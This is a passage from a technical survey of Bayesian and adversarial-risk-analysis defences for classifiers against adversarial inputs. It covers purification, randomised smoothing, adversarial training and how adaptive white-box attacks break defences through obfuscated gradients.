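The operation-time defence has the lowest possible error when its attack model is right, and it is the only defence whose stated variance matches its error on altered inputs. The training-time defence with the shortcut makes the same predictions but is overconfident. Both defences make larger errors than an undefended model if nobody alters the inputs.

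### Purification

Adversarial purification defences clean an input at operation time, before an ordinary classifier labels it. Most recent versions use a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images. DiffPure, from 2022, adds noise to x' to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses the diffusion model to remove all the noise. The added noise also destroys some of the picture. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that DiffPure lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 96% to 90% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

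Arce and colleagues describe purification as an approximation to their method that replaces the distribution over original inputs with one restored input. In the single-number example, a purifier would return x = 1 and lose the remaining variance of 0.5. The prediction for y would still be 1, but with variance 1 instead of 1.5.

Keeping only the most likely original, instead of averaging over the possible ones, can change a classifier's decision. In the mail example with q = 0.5, a message with both words is slightly more likely to be unaltered than to have begun with "prize" alone. A purifier that keeps the likelier original leaves the message unchanged, and the ordinary filter delivers it. If delivering spam and blocking legitimate mail are equally bad, a defender who averages over both originals blocks it.

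Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, derive a purifier from Bayes' rule. They look for the image x and the attack parameters a, such as the position of a patch or the pattern of a blur, that together maximise

log p(x) + log p(a) + log p(x'|x, a).

A diffusion model supplies the first term, and the defender chooses the second, usually to favour small changes. The third is large when applying the attack a to x gives a result close to x'. Nan and colleagues show that one earlier purification method is a special case in which the attacker may add any pattern and all patterns are equally likely. Every image x then explains x' equally well, so the method maximises only log p(x) and uses the observed image only as the starting point of the search.

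Their method requires the type of attack to be specified in advance. On traffic signs that an attacker had blurred, distorted or partly covered, it classified 71% correctly on average when given the type and 57% when it had to allow for four types at once, compared with 43% for DiffPure. A defender thus gains from a good model of the attack even if she keeps only one possible original input.

### Randomised smoothing as a special case

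Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It takes any classifier f, adds random normal noise η with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, and returns the most frequent answer:

g(x') = arg max_c P(f(x' + η) = c).

Arce and colleagues derive this defence from their own under three assumptions:

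1. The defender uses a single set of parameters β̂, the most probable one, so there is no average over networks. What remains is the average of p(y|x, β̂) over the possible originals x, weighted by p(x|x').
2. All inputs are equally common, so p(x) is constant. By Bayes' rule p(x|x') is proportional to p(x'|x) p(x), and now to p(x'|x) alone.
3. The attacker adds normal noise, so p(x'|x) is proportional to exp(−‖x' − x‖² / 2σ²). Swapping x and x' leaves this expression unchanged. Read as a function of x, it is therefore a normal distribution centred on x' with the same σ.

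The defender's prediction is then the average of the network's predicted probabilities over noisy copies of x'. This is randomised smoothing, except that Cohen and colleagues count votes for each class instead of averaging probabilities.

The second assumption is the least realistic because it makes random static as likely as a photograph. In the single-number example, a defender who observes 2 would then estimate the original as 2 with variance 1, instead of 1 with variance 0.5.

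Smoothing nevertheless comes with a guarantee that the more realistic calculation lacks. Let p_A be the probability of the most frequent answer under noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that no change to the input of length less than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker could change a hundred pixels by 0.06 each without any effect on the answer.

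The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. An attacker who moves the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The defender knows only that 90% of the original cloud falls in class A. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat, at right angles to the attacker's move, and 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. A move of 0.3, or 0.6 standard deviations, then leaves 75% of the cloud in class A. A move of 0.64 reduces the share to 50%, and the answer may change.

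The guarantee holds however much the attacker knows about the classifier. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the ImageNet photographs they tested as correctly classified under any change of length up to 0.5, but only 12% for changes up to 3. Each certificate took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

The proof does not carry over to the general Bayesian average, because the possible originals no longer move with the input. If they are training images, they stay fixed and only their weights change. If two training images are a distance of 6 apart and the assumed attack is normal noise with σ = 0.5, moving x' by 0.5 towards the second image multiplies its weight relative to the first by about 160,000. A small move can therefore shift nearly all the weight to an image of another class. The average gives the defender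 the highest expected utility if her probabilities are right, but it does not limit what an attacker can do if those probabilities are wrong.

Averaging over several networks does not by itself invalidate the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that a later result covers functions that return probabilities, and an equally weighted average of networks is such a function. The proof depends on the flat distribution over inputs and the normal noise. From the standpoint of ARA, the assumed attacker is also odd because it adds random noise, which no real attacker would do. Smoothing protects against deliberate changes because of how the noisy copies overlap, regardless of whether the attack model is realistic.

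The theorem places no conditions on f, which may even be random, so a defender can bring back a realistic p(x) without losing the guarantee by making purification part of f. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) proposes adding noise to the input, purifying it, and averaging several such runs, and interprets the result as a smoothed classifier. *DensePure* (2022) comes closer to the Bayesian average by using a diffusion model to draw several possible clean images given the input and taking a majority vote over their labels.

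### Storage, computing time and attack probabilities

Arce and colleagues' defence requires a lot of computation. The defender must keep the training set available while the classifier is in use, and for every input she must compute an attack on every training image for every sampled network. Their timing tests used only 5 networks and a random 100 training images, but the online version still took 2.47 seconds per MNIST digit on a powerful graphics processor, about 1,500 times as long as the undefended network. With all 60,000 training images, it would take about 25 minutes per digit if the time grows in proportion. On small tables of numbers, such as measurements of wines, it took only about five times as long as ordinary prediction.

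Many attacks also have no formula for p(x'|x_i, β_s). PGD often starts from a random point near the original, and the defender may also model its steps as random. To find the probability that PGD turns x_i into x', she would have to add up the probabilities of all the starting points and settings that lead there. She can run the attack repeatedly, but cannot compute this probability.

Arce and colleagues mention neural methods for inference from simulations as promising but do not test them. The defender would simulate many attacks on clean images, then train a network on the pairs of original and altered images to infer the original from the altered version. She would not need the attack's formula, and she would no longer need the stored images after training.

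FlowPure does something close to this. Collaert and colleagues attack clean images with PGD, choosing the maximum size of the change at random each time. They then train a network v on points along the straight line from the altered image x' to the original x,

x_t = (1 − t) x' + t x, with t between 0 and 1,

by minimising ‖v(x_t, t) − (x − x')‖². The network learns in which direction to move an image to undo the attack. A squared error is smallest when the prediction is an average, so at t = 0 the network points from x' to the average of its likely originals. To purify an image, the defender follows the network's directions from t = 0 to t = 1.

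The method still returns a single image, so the defender does not learn how uncertain the original is. A network trained on the same pairs could also take random noise as an input and produce a different possible original on each run. The defender could then average the classifier's answers over these images. A second limitation is that Collaert and colleagues simulated only attackers who knew the classifier but not the purifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92% against such attackers, but about 1% against one who knew both.

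More flexible inference still depends on the attack model. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) studies neural likelihood estimation, in which a network learns from simulations how probable each observation is. It proves that the resulting posterior is not robust when outliers replace a small share of the data, and offers a method that is. An attack that the defender never simulated is such an outlier. But this method may help the defender less than it helps a scientist with many measurements, because the defender has only one observation of each input, and the attacker chose it.

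## Adversarial training as a special case of Bayesian training

With an operation-time defence, the defender must reason about the attacker for every input, which took Arce and colleagues more than two seconds for one handwritten digit. With a training-time defence, she does this work during training, so the classifier runs at its normal speed. The best-known training-time defence is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave its usual form in 2018. Arce and colleagues derive it as a limit of Bayesian training against an uncertain attacker.

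### An inner search and an outer fit

Let L(x, y; β) = −log p(y|x, β) be the loss of a network with weights β on an image x whose true label is y. The loss is 0.11 if the network gives the true label a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if it gives 10%. Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest total loss on the training images. Adversarial training solves

min_β Σ_i max_{z ∈ B(x_i)} L(z, y_i; β),

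where B(x_i) contains every image within a set distance of the training image x_i. The inner maximum is a search for the most damaging alteration of each image, and the outer minimum fits the weights to the images that the search finds.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so the defender approximates the solution by running PGD from each image against the current weights. She treats the altered images as fixed, changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss on them, and searches again, because alterations that caused errors under the old weights may not cause them under the new ones. Danskin's theorem justifies holding the images fixed if the search has found the worst ones. With ten PGD steps per image, the defender computes about eleven times as many gradients as in ordinary training.

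This is the minimax rule, applied to each image separately, with B(x_i) as the list of changes that the attacker can make.

### Averaging each label's probability over attacks

In the Bayesian version, Arce and colleagues assume that somebody altered each training image before it received its label. The defender does not see the altered image x', so she averages the probability of the label over everything that x_i might have become:

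p(y_i|x_i, β) = ∫ p(y_i|x', β) p(x'|x_i, β) dx'.

Their printed equation has p(y_i|x_i, β) inside the integral in place of p(y_i|x', β). This must be a slip, because the printed factor does not depend on x'. It would come out of the integral, the attack probabilities would integrate to 1, and the attack would have no effect on training. Their explanation of the equation and all their later formulas agree with the version above.

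By Bayes' rule, the posterior for the weights is

p(β|T) ∝ p(β) Π_i ∫ p(y_i|x', β) p(x'|x_i, β) dx'.

Weights gain posterior probability if the network labels altered training images correctly. The defender only has to simulate attacks forwards, from the original to the altered image, so she needs no model of which images are common. When an input arrives, she averages the predictions of networks drawn from this posterior, as she would if there were no attacker. In Arce and colleagues' timing tests on MNIST, their slowest defence of this kind increased the time per training step from 2.5 to 4.7 milliseconds but did not increase the time to classify a digit.

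Nobody can compute this posterior for a neural network either. Arce and colleagues use variational inference, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(β). In their case q has an independent normal distribution for each weight, and training adjusts the means and spreads to maximise

E_q[Σ_i log ∫ p(y_i|x', β) p(x'|x_i, β) dx'] − KL(q ‖ p(β)).

Here E_q is the average over networks drawn from q, and KL measures how far q is from the prior. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second discourages q from leaving the prior unless the data justify it.

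The integral inside the logarithm is a problem, because the logarithm of an estimate is too low on average. Suppose that an image has two equally likely altered versions, and the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. The average probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. A defender who simulates only one attack gets −0.11 or −2.30, and these average −1.20. Arce and colleagues therefore put the logarithm inside the integral and maximise

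E_q[Σ_i ∫ log p(y_i|x', β) p(x'|x_i, β) dx'] − KL(q ‖ p(β)).

By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so this objective is a lower bound on the original one. A few simulated attacks now give an unbiased estimate of the objective. In each training step, the defender draws a network from q, alters a batch of images with a noisy attack on that network, and adjusts the means and spreads of q to raise the log probability of the true labels.

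### The limit, step by step

To recover adversarial training, Arce and colleagues begin with the logarithm of the posterior,

log p(β|T) = log p(β) + Σ_i log ∫ p(y_i|x', β) p(x'|x_i, β) dx' + constant,

and simplify it in three steps.

1. The defender puts all the attack probability on the worst image in the allowed set, x_i* = arg max_{z ∈ B(x_i)} L(z, y_i; β). Only p(y_i|x_i*, β) remains of the integral, and its logarithm is −L(x_i*, y_i; β).
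2. She keeps only the most probable weights instead of a distribution. These are the weights that minimise Σ_i L(x_i*, y_i; β) − log p(β).
3. She uses a flat prior, so log p(β) is constant and drops out. Substituting the definition of x_i* gives min_β Σ_i max_{z ∈ B(x_i)} L(z, y_i; β).

Step 3 matters least. If each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation s, −log p(β) is ‖β‖²/(2s²) plus a constant. The first term is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, so adversarial training with weight decay corresponds to using this prior.

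Step 1 has a problem that Arce and colleagues do not discuss. In their model the attack comes before the label, so the attack distribution p(x'|x_i, β) cannot depend on y_i. But the worst image does depend on y_i, because the attacker tries to move the image away from its true label. Suppose the only labels are 3 and 8, and the attacker can push the probability of "3" down to 0.3 if an image is a 3, and the probability of "8" down to 0.2 if the same image is an 8. The formula then gives the two labels probabilities that add up to 0.5, so it is not a probability model for labels, and the result is not strictly a posterior.

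The defender can avoid this by having the simulated attacker move the image away from the network's predicted label. This changes nothing for training images that the network classifies correctly. For the others, the attack moves the image away from a wrong label, which may help the network, so the limit is no longer exactly the minimax objective.

### Three losses for the same attacks

For the image with two equally likely altered versions, the Bayesian loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. The average loss that Arce and colleagues use in practice is 1.20, and the worst-case loss of adversarial training is 2.30. The losses are in this order for any distribution of attacks within the allowed set, so a defender with a low worst-case loss also has low Bayesian and average losses under every such distribution.

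The losses also differ in which attack they make the network learn from. The last two columns of the table show how fast each loss falls as training raises the network's log odds for the true label on one of the altered versions.

| Loss | Value | Version with probability 0.9 | Version with probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Worst-case | 2.30 | 0 | 0.90 |

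Adversarial training ignores the attack that the network already withstands. The average loss gives most of the weight to the attack that succeeds and some to the other. The Bayesian loss weights the two equally here, but it gives little weight to attacks that are almost certain to succeed. If the probability on the second version were 0.001 instead of 0.1, improving it would have about a hundredth of the effect of improving the first.

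This happens because the Bayesian loss depends only on the average probability over attacks. A network that gives the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two versions has the same loss as one that gives it 0.5 on both. Arce and colleagues also describe a way to train on the Bayesian loss directly. The defender simulates several altered copies of each image and weights the gradient from each copy by the probability the network assigns to the true label on that copy. In the example the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so attacks that the network already handles well have more influence on training.

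Arce and colleagues present the average loss as a tractable substitute for the Bayesian one, but it is the better objective for a defender who will use the classifier. In use, the network makes a prediction for each altered image alone, so its log loss averaged over attacks is the average loss. Under ARA, the defender maximises her expected utility over attacks, which means minimising the average loss if her utility is the negative log loss.

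The difference can be large. Suppose a network can only gain protection against one attack by losing it against another, so its probabilities for the true label under the two attacks are p and 1 − p. The defender thinks the first attack has an 80% chance. The Bayesian loss is lowest when 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) is highest, at p = 1. That network gives the true label zero probability under the second attack, so its log loss there is infinite. The average loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.50.

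This is also why the shortcut of averaging logarithms had a smaller error on altered inputs than the exact training-time calculation did in the earlier example with a single number as input.

### Training large networks with noisy attacks

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020), Gallego and colleagues proposed a training-time defence for large networks that models both the defender's uncertainty about the attacker and the attacker's uncertainty about the defender's network.

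For the defender's doubt, they simulate an attack as a series of noisy steps,

x_{t+1} = x_t − ε sign(∇ₓ log p(y|x_t, β)) + ξ_t,

where ξ_t is normal noise with variance 2ε. For each attack, the defender draws the step size ε from a gamma or a rescaled Beta distribution and the number of steps from a Poisson distribution, which covers the whole numbers from 0 upwards. A single step without noise is FGSM, and adversarial training with FGSM then corresponds to an attack distribution with all its probability on one altered image.

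The noise turns the search for the worst image into sampling. If the steps are small enough and follow the full gradient, this technique, called Langevin dynamics, samples altered images with a frequency proportional to exp(L) = 1/p(y|x', β). An image on which the network gives the true label a probability of 0.1 is then sampled nine times as often as one on which it gives 0.9. The formula above uses only the sign of the gradient, so its samples match these frequencies roughly at best.

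The noise level as printed also seems too large for images. With ε = 0.01 and ten steps, the gradient moves a pixel by at most 0.1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise this large would hide most digits, so a defender would have to reduce it.

To represent the attacker's doubt about the network, the defender trains several networks at once and adds noise to their weights as well. Gallego Alcalá writes the update as

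β_{t+1} = β_t + η ∇_β(log p(y|x, β) + log p(β)) + N(0, 2η),

where η is the step size and x is either a clean image or an attacked one, in equal proportions. With the right scaling, the noise keeps the networks spread over the weights that are plausible given the data. If the attacker may not even know what type of model he faces, Gallego and colleagues suggest drawing it at random, for example a logistic regression or a neural network.

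The printed update formula omits a factor equal to the number of training images. The defender must multiply the gradient of log p(y|x, β) by this factor because the update uses a single image to estimate the gradient over the whole training set. Without it, 50,000 images would count for no more than one, and the networks would differ from each other far more than the data justify.

The 2020 algorithm also probably does not represent an ignorant attacker. It keeps a set of networks β₁, …, β_K, computes an attack on each image from every network, and trains network i on the attack computed from network i. Each network therefore faces an attacker who knows its weights exactly. To represent an attacker who can only guess at the weights, the defender could train network i on attacks computed from one of the other networks.

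### Keeping outputs and densities alike

Gallego and colleagues train on more than the loss. For a clean image x and its attacked version x', they maximise

log p(y|x, β) + log p(y|x', β) − |f_β(x) − f_β(x')| − |log p(x|β) − log p(x'|β)|.

The first two terms reward the right label on both images. The third penalises any difference between f_β(x) and f_β(x'), the network's raw label scores for the two images before it converts them into probabilities. This penalty comes from an earlier method called adversarial logit pairing.

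The last term penalises a change in p(x|β), the probability density of the image itself. A classifier does not normally provide one, so Gallego and colleagues construct it from the scores by setting

p(x, y|β) = exp(f_β(x)[y]) / Z(β),

where f_β(x)[y] is the score for label y and Z(β) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Adding up over the labels gives p(x|β). Z(β) is usually impossible to compute, but it cancels in the difference. Suppose that an attack changes the scores for three labels from 5, 1 and 0 to 3, 1 and 0. The network's probability for the first label falls from 98% to 84%, and the last term is 1.85.

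This term is zero whenever the scores do not change, because the difference in log densities can never be larger than the largest change in a single score. Gallego and colleagues describe their condition, p(x, y|β) ≈ p(x', y|β), as slightly stronger than the aim of logit pairing. Under their definition of the density, however, this condition means that the scores for x and x' are equal, which the logit pairing penalty already enforces.

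They want equal densities because Bayes' rule would then make p(x|x'), the distribution over originals, equal to the attack distribution p(x'|x). They argue that the defender can then classify x' directly, without searching for the original. But the density in Bayes' rule describes the inputs the defender receives, including altered ones, whereas the network's density describes only unaltered inputs. The two are equal only if attacks leave the overall distribution of inputs unchanged, so the argument is a heuristic.

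On MNIST, Gallego and colleagues measured the average gap in log density between test images and the same images after a PGD attack. The gap was 2.20 without a defence, 1.76 after adversarial training and 0.07 with their method. The penalty therefore worked as intended, although a small gap does not guarantee correct predictions.

Gallego Alcalá's thesis presents the scheme without the two penalties. Its spam tests also drop the noisy attack steps, because spammers add or remove whole words, and small gradient steps cannot turn one word into another. This leaves the attacker's uncertainty about the model, which the thesis represents with five sampled networks.

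### Dropping only one of the two simplifications

Adversarial training can be derived from Bayesian training by replacing the distribution over attacks with the worst image and the distribution over weights with a single best set of weights. A defender can make either simplification without the other.

*Adv-BNN* (2018) keeps the distribution over weights and trains on worst-case images. For each training image, it searches the allowed set for the alteration that most reduces the expected log probability of the true label over random weights, and it fits the weight distribution by variational inference. It interprets the resulting objective as a lower bound on the probability of the training data, looser than the usual variational bound because the worst image in the set cannot score better than the original.

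For linear models, the defender can solve the inner search exactly. If an attacker can move x by at most δ, he can shift the prediction β·x by at most δ‖β‖, so the worst squared error is (|y − β·x| + δ‖β‖)². *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives closed-form losses for regression with normal noise and for a wider family that includes logistic regression. It multiplies the prior by exp(−loss) and calls the result a Gibbs posterior. This avoids the difficulty with label-dependent attacks because exp(−loss) does not have to be a probability model for the labels. However, the defender can no longer interpret the posterior as her beliefs after seeing the data under a stated model.

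*How to beat a Bayesian adversary* (2024) instead draws attacks from a probability distribution and trains a single set of weights. Its algorithm, Abram, approximates that distribution with a set of moving particles while gradient descent fits the weights. The distributional adversarial training of Dong and colleagues (2024) also uses distributions of attacks, and Arce and colleagues class it as heuristic.

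### Bayesian adversarial learning

Ye and Zhu's *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018) drops both simplifications. Ye and Zhu argued that a model trained on a single worst case may fail sharply against attacks outside the limits assumed in training, so they put distributions over both the altered data and the weights. The earlier formula for their attacker, written for weights β and an altered data set T', is

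p(T'|β, T) ∝ exp(L(T'; β) − α c(T', T)),

where L is the loss and αc the weighted cost of the changes. A learner who faces T' draws weights with probability

p(β|T') ∝ exp(−L(T'; β)) p(β).

The algorithm alternates between the two draws, as in Gibbs sampling, a standard way to draw from a joint distribution by repeatedly drawing each variable given the others. This works if the two formulas are conditional distributions of one joint distribution.

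Arce and colleagues prove that no such joint distribution exists. Any joint distribution that agrees with the learner's formula must have the form exp(−L(T'; β)) p(β) g(T'), where g does not depend on β, so the attacker's distribution for T' must be proportional to exp(−L(T'; β)) g(T'). To match the attacker's actual formula, g(T') would have to be proportional to exp(2L(T'; β) − α c(T', T)), which is impossible because that expression depends on β through the loss. The only exception is a loss that is the sum of a term in the data alone and a term in the weights alone, and no useful classifier has such a loss.

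The contradiction appears even with only two networks, A and B, that are equally likely a priori, and two altered data sets, 1 and 2, that have the same attack cost. Network A has a loss of 1.10 on data set 1 and 0 on data set 2, and B has the reverse. Since exp(1.10) is about 3, the attacker responds to A with data set 1 in 75% of cases, while the learner responds to data set 1 with B in 75% of cases. No joint distribution can match both players' responses, because data set 1 would have to be more likely with A than with B and also less likely.

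The alternating draws still settle into a pattern here, with each network appearing half of the time. But network A occurs together with data set 1 in 37.5% of the rounds if the analyst records the pair after each of the attacker's moves, and in only 12.5% if she records it after each of the learner's moves. A valid Gibbs sampler would give the same frequency at both moments.

In larger problems, the draws may not settle at all. R-bloggers' *Gibbs sampling with incompatible conditionals* (2019) describes a sampler that seems to converge although it has no joint distribution. Xi'an, in *Bayesian GANs [#2]*, reports a simple one that did not converge. That sampler came from a related method for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces artificial data and another tries to tell them from real data. *Bayesian Modelling and Monte Carlo Inference for GAN* proves that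 this method's conditional distributions may likewise fit no joint distribution.

The first reviewer of *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (NeurIPS 2018) raised the issue before the paper appeared. In the published reviews, the reviewer compared the method to the Bayesian treatment of GANs and objected that, without an analysis of the joint posterior, readers could not tell what distribution over the weights the algorithm arrives at. Arce and colleagues criticize only the formal claim and do not dispute that the method may work in practice.

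There is a reason why it might. Suppose that the defender does not draw entirely new weights after each attack, but moves the old ones by a small noisy gradient step and then simulates a fresh attack. At given weights β, the average step from the loss follows the gradient of

−Σ_i log ∫ exp(L(x', y_i; β) − α c(x', x_i)) dx'.

This is an ordinary function of β, so the distribution of the weights approaches one proportional to the prior times the exponential of this function. According to *Bayesian Adversarial Learning (NeurIPS 2018)*, seunghan96's reading notes on the paper, Ye and Zhu's practical algorithm updates the weights in small noisy gradient steps. It may therefore come close to this distribution, which is not the posterior that the paper describes.

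The loss in this formula lies between the average and the worst case. With the two equally likely altered versions from before, it is the logarithm of the average of 1/0.9 and 1/0.1, which is 1.71. A defender can choose any point in between with

(1/λ) log ∫ exp(λ L(x', y; β)) p(x'|x) dx'.

In the example, this gives 1.20 as λ approaches 0, 1.71 for λ = 1, 2.23 for λ = 10, and 2.30 in the limit of large λ. With λ = −1 it gives the Bayesian loss, 0.69. The defender can interpret λ as how strongly the attacker favours damaging changes. She then has to estimate only one number, but it does not reflect which damaging changes are easy for him to make.

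### When the worst case follows from the attacker's aims

Almost any method that minimises a loss plus a penalty is a limit of some Bayesian method, if exp(−loss) can serve as the likelihood and exp(−penalty) as the prior. Arce and colleagues note, for example, that replacing the flat prior with a suitable one leads to adversarial logit pairing. But this prior depends on the training images and the attacks against them, so it cannot represent what the defender believed before seeing any data. If "special case" meant no more than this, calling adversarial training a special case of Bayesian training would show only that the notation is general.

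The decision rule of ARA gives the connection more content. Under that rule, the defender minimises

Σ_i ∫ L(x', y_i; β) p(x'|x_i, y_i, β) dx',

and the attack distribution may depend on her weights. Suppose she believes that the attacker sees her network, wants only to increase her loss, can make any change within B(x_i) and always finds the worst one. All the probability then lies on the worst image, and the expected loss is the loss of adversarial training. She needs neither a prior nor a probability model in which the attack comes before the label. Adversarial training is therefore the right choice for a defender who holds these beliefs, and she can ask of each one whether it fits her attacker.

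In a zero-sum contest, the defender gains nothing from a distribution over attacks. In the earlier example, the network gives the true label probabilities p and 1 − p under two attacks. An attacker who sees the network uses the second attack when p is above 0.5 and the first when it is below, so the defender's best choice is p = 0.5, with a loss of 0.69. An attacker who cannot see the network does best to use each attack half of the time, since the defender could exploit any other proportion, and her best reply is again p = 0.5. This second argument relies on the loss being convex in the defender's choice, which is true in the example but not for the weights of a neural network.

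The distribution over attacks matters when the attacker has other aims or limits. Suppose the second attack takes him more effort, and past cases suggest that he will use the first 80% of the time whatever the defender does. Setting p = 0.8 then lowers her expected loss from 0.69 to 0.50. If the forecast is wrong and he always uses the second attack, her loss is 1.61.

She can include this risk in the forecast. If she gives the 80% forecast a 60% chance of being right, and otherwise expects the second attack every time, the overall chance of the first attack is 48%. The best network then has p = 0.48, which is nearly the same network adversarial training would have given her.

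## Tests against attackers who know the model

A defender who uses ARA forecasts attacks from guesses about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Her probabilities may not help against an attacker who has her network's weights and a description of her defence, because he can search for any alteration that works, however unlikely she thought it.

### The case against averaging over attacks

Averaging over possible weights does not hide a classifier from an attacker. The defender draws S sets of weights β₁, …, β_S, stores them, and returns the average probability of each label. Anyone who has the same S networks can compute the same average, and its gradient is

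∇ₓ log p(y|x') = Σ_s r_s ∇ₓ log p(y|x', β_s), where r_s = p(y|x', β_s) / Σ_k p(y|x', β_k).

With five networks, a step of PGD takes about five times as much computing as it would against one, which is hardly an obstacle.

Training on a distribution of attacks has a different weakness, because the attacker may choose one that the defender almost never simulated. Suppose again that a network can only become more robust to one attack by becoming less robust to another, so it gives the true label probability p under the first attack and 1 − p under the second. A defender who thinks the second attack has a 1% chance does best with p = 0.99 and expects an average loss of 0.06. An attacker who has studied the network uses the second attack every time, which raises the defender's loss to 4.61. A worst-case defender with p = 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.69.

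Adding noise to the simulated attacks doesn't solve this for images. Suppose the defender simulates a single gradient step on an MNIST digit and adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the 784 pixels. The noise has a length of about 2.8 in nearly every draw. If the most damaging image is a distance of 1 from the result of the gradient step, fewer than one draw in 10^200 will come within 1 of it. The network may still classify that image correctly if what it learned from the simulated images carries over, but the defender can only find out by testing.

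### Forecasting an informed attacker

Both examples concern a defender who fixes her attack probabilities without asking how they depend on her network. In ARA's sequential model, the attacker sees her choice d before he acts, so her forecast p(a|d) can change with d. Suppose she knows his aims and can compute his best attack. All the probability then lies on that attack. If his gain is exactly her loss, the attack that is best for him is the worst one for her, and her rule becomes

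d* = arg max_d min_a ψ_D(d, a),

which is minimax. ARA is therefore no weaker than worst-case training against an informed opponent with opposite interests, but it is no stronger either. The defender has to run the same search for damaging alterations, and if her search misses one, so does her forecast.

She may still be uncertain about an attacker who knows everything about her network. For example, she may not know which alterations he can make. Madry and colleagues produced the best-known adversarially trained network for MNIST, using a limit on the change to each pixel during training. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) found that network highly susceptible to attackers who instead faced a limit on the total length of the change or on the number of pixels changed.

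These limits allow different images. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can make a total change of length 8.4 to a digit, but can't turn a black pixel white. An attacker limited to a change of length 2 can completely invert four pixels.

Suppose every attacker knows the network perfectly. Network A classifies 90% of images correctly under the best attack with a limit on the change to each pixel, and 10% under the best attack with a limit on the overall length of the change. Network B scores 70% and 60%. The defender should prefer A if more than about 71% of attackers face the per-pixel limit, and B otherwise. A defender who uses minimax over both kinds of attack always chooses B.

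The relative harm of different mistakes also matters when the attacker knows the model. Suppose that for a driverless car, missing a stop sign is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly. The car should then stop whenever the probability of a stop sign exceeds about 1%. An attacker who wants it to drive on has to push the probability below 1% instead of 50%, a further drop of 4.6 in the log odds. An attacker who only wants to cause needless stops has an easier job. Standard adversarial training counts both mistakes equally, so a defender who uses it has to account for the difference in harm separately.

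ARA can also keep its advantage in accuracy on unaltered inputs, because it allows for the possibility that nobody attacks. How much this matters depends on a network's true accuracy under attack, which is easy to overestimate.

### Misleading gradients

If a defender rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing an image to her network, a tiny change to a pixel at 0 disappears in the rounding. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Measured accuracy is then the same with and without an attack.

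Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 makes the gradient zero, so a test that relies on the gradient will report that the classifier is robust whether or not the rounding protects it. On MNIST, this result is nearly right for an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3, since most pixels are close to 0 or 1 and he cannot push them past the halfway point. It can be badly wrong for an attacker who may make a change of Euclidean length 2, because he can flip 15 pixels by raising each from 0 to 0.51. A better attacker rounds the image as usual when he computes the network's answer, but calculates the gradient as if the rounding had left the pixels unchanged.

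Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner named this problem obfuscated gradients in 2018. They studied nine defences from papers accepted at one major machine-learning conference that year. The designers had claimed, but not mathematically proved, that these defences were robust against white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

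Some of these defences have nonzero gradients that are still hard for an attacker to use. Some are random, for example because they add noise or pick a network by chance, so the gradient from one draw may point in the wrong direction for the next, and the attacker has to average over many draws. Others pass the input through a long chain of computations, such as the steps of a diffusion model, in which the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large.

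The attacker also has to average the networks' probabilities, not their log losses. Suppose two networks give the true label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the defender uses the average, 0.5. To lower it much further, the attacker must fool the first network. If he follows the gradient of the average probability, both networks have equal influence on his next step, measured by how the objective responds to each one's log odds. If he follows the gradient of the average log loss, the network he has already fooled has 99 times as much influence as the other. His attack then stalls, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

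In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen published defences whose designers had mostly tried to test them against adaptive attacks, and broke all of them. They found that no standard attack works for every defence, so the tester has to identify what a defence depends on and design an attack against it. This usually means including every component in the computation, averaging over any randomness, and choosing an objective that improves only when the defence comes closer to giving a wrong answer. The tester should also add attack steps and new starting points until the model's accuracy stops falling.

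An attack may be failing for technical reasons if many steps do no more damage than one, or if an attacker who knows the network does worse than one who doesn't. The same is true if an attacker sometimes fails when there is no limit on the change, since he could replace the image altogether.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) gives an idea of how much these choices matter. Its adversarially trained MNIST network had an accuracy of 95.6% under a single-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. Accuracy fell to 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and to 89.3% under 100 steps from 20 starting points.

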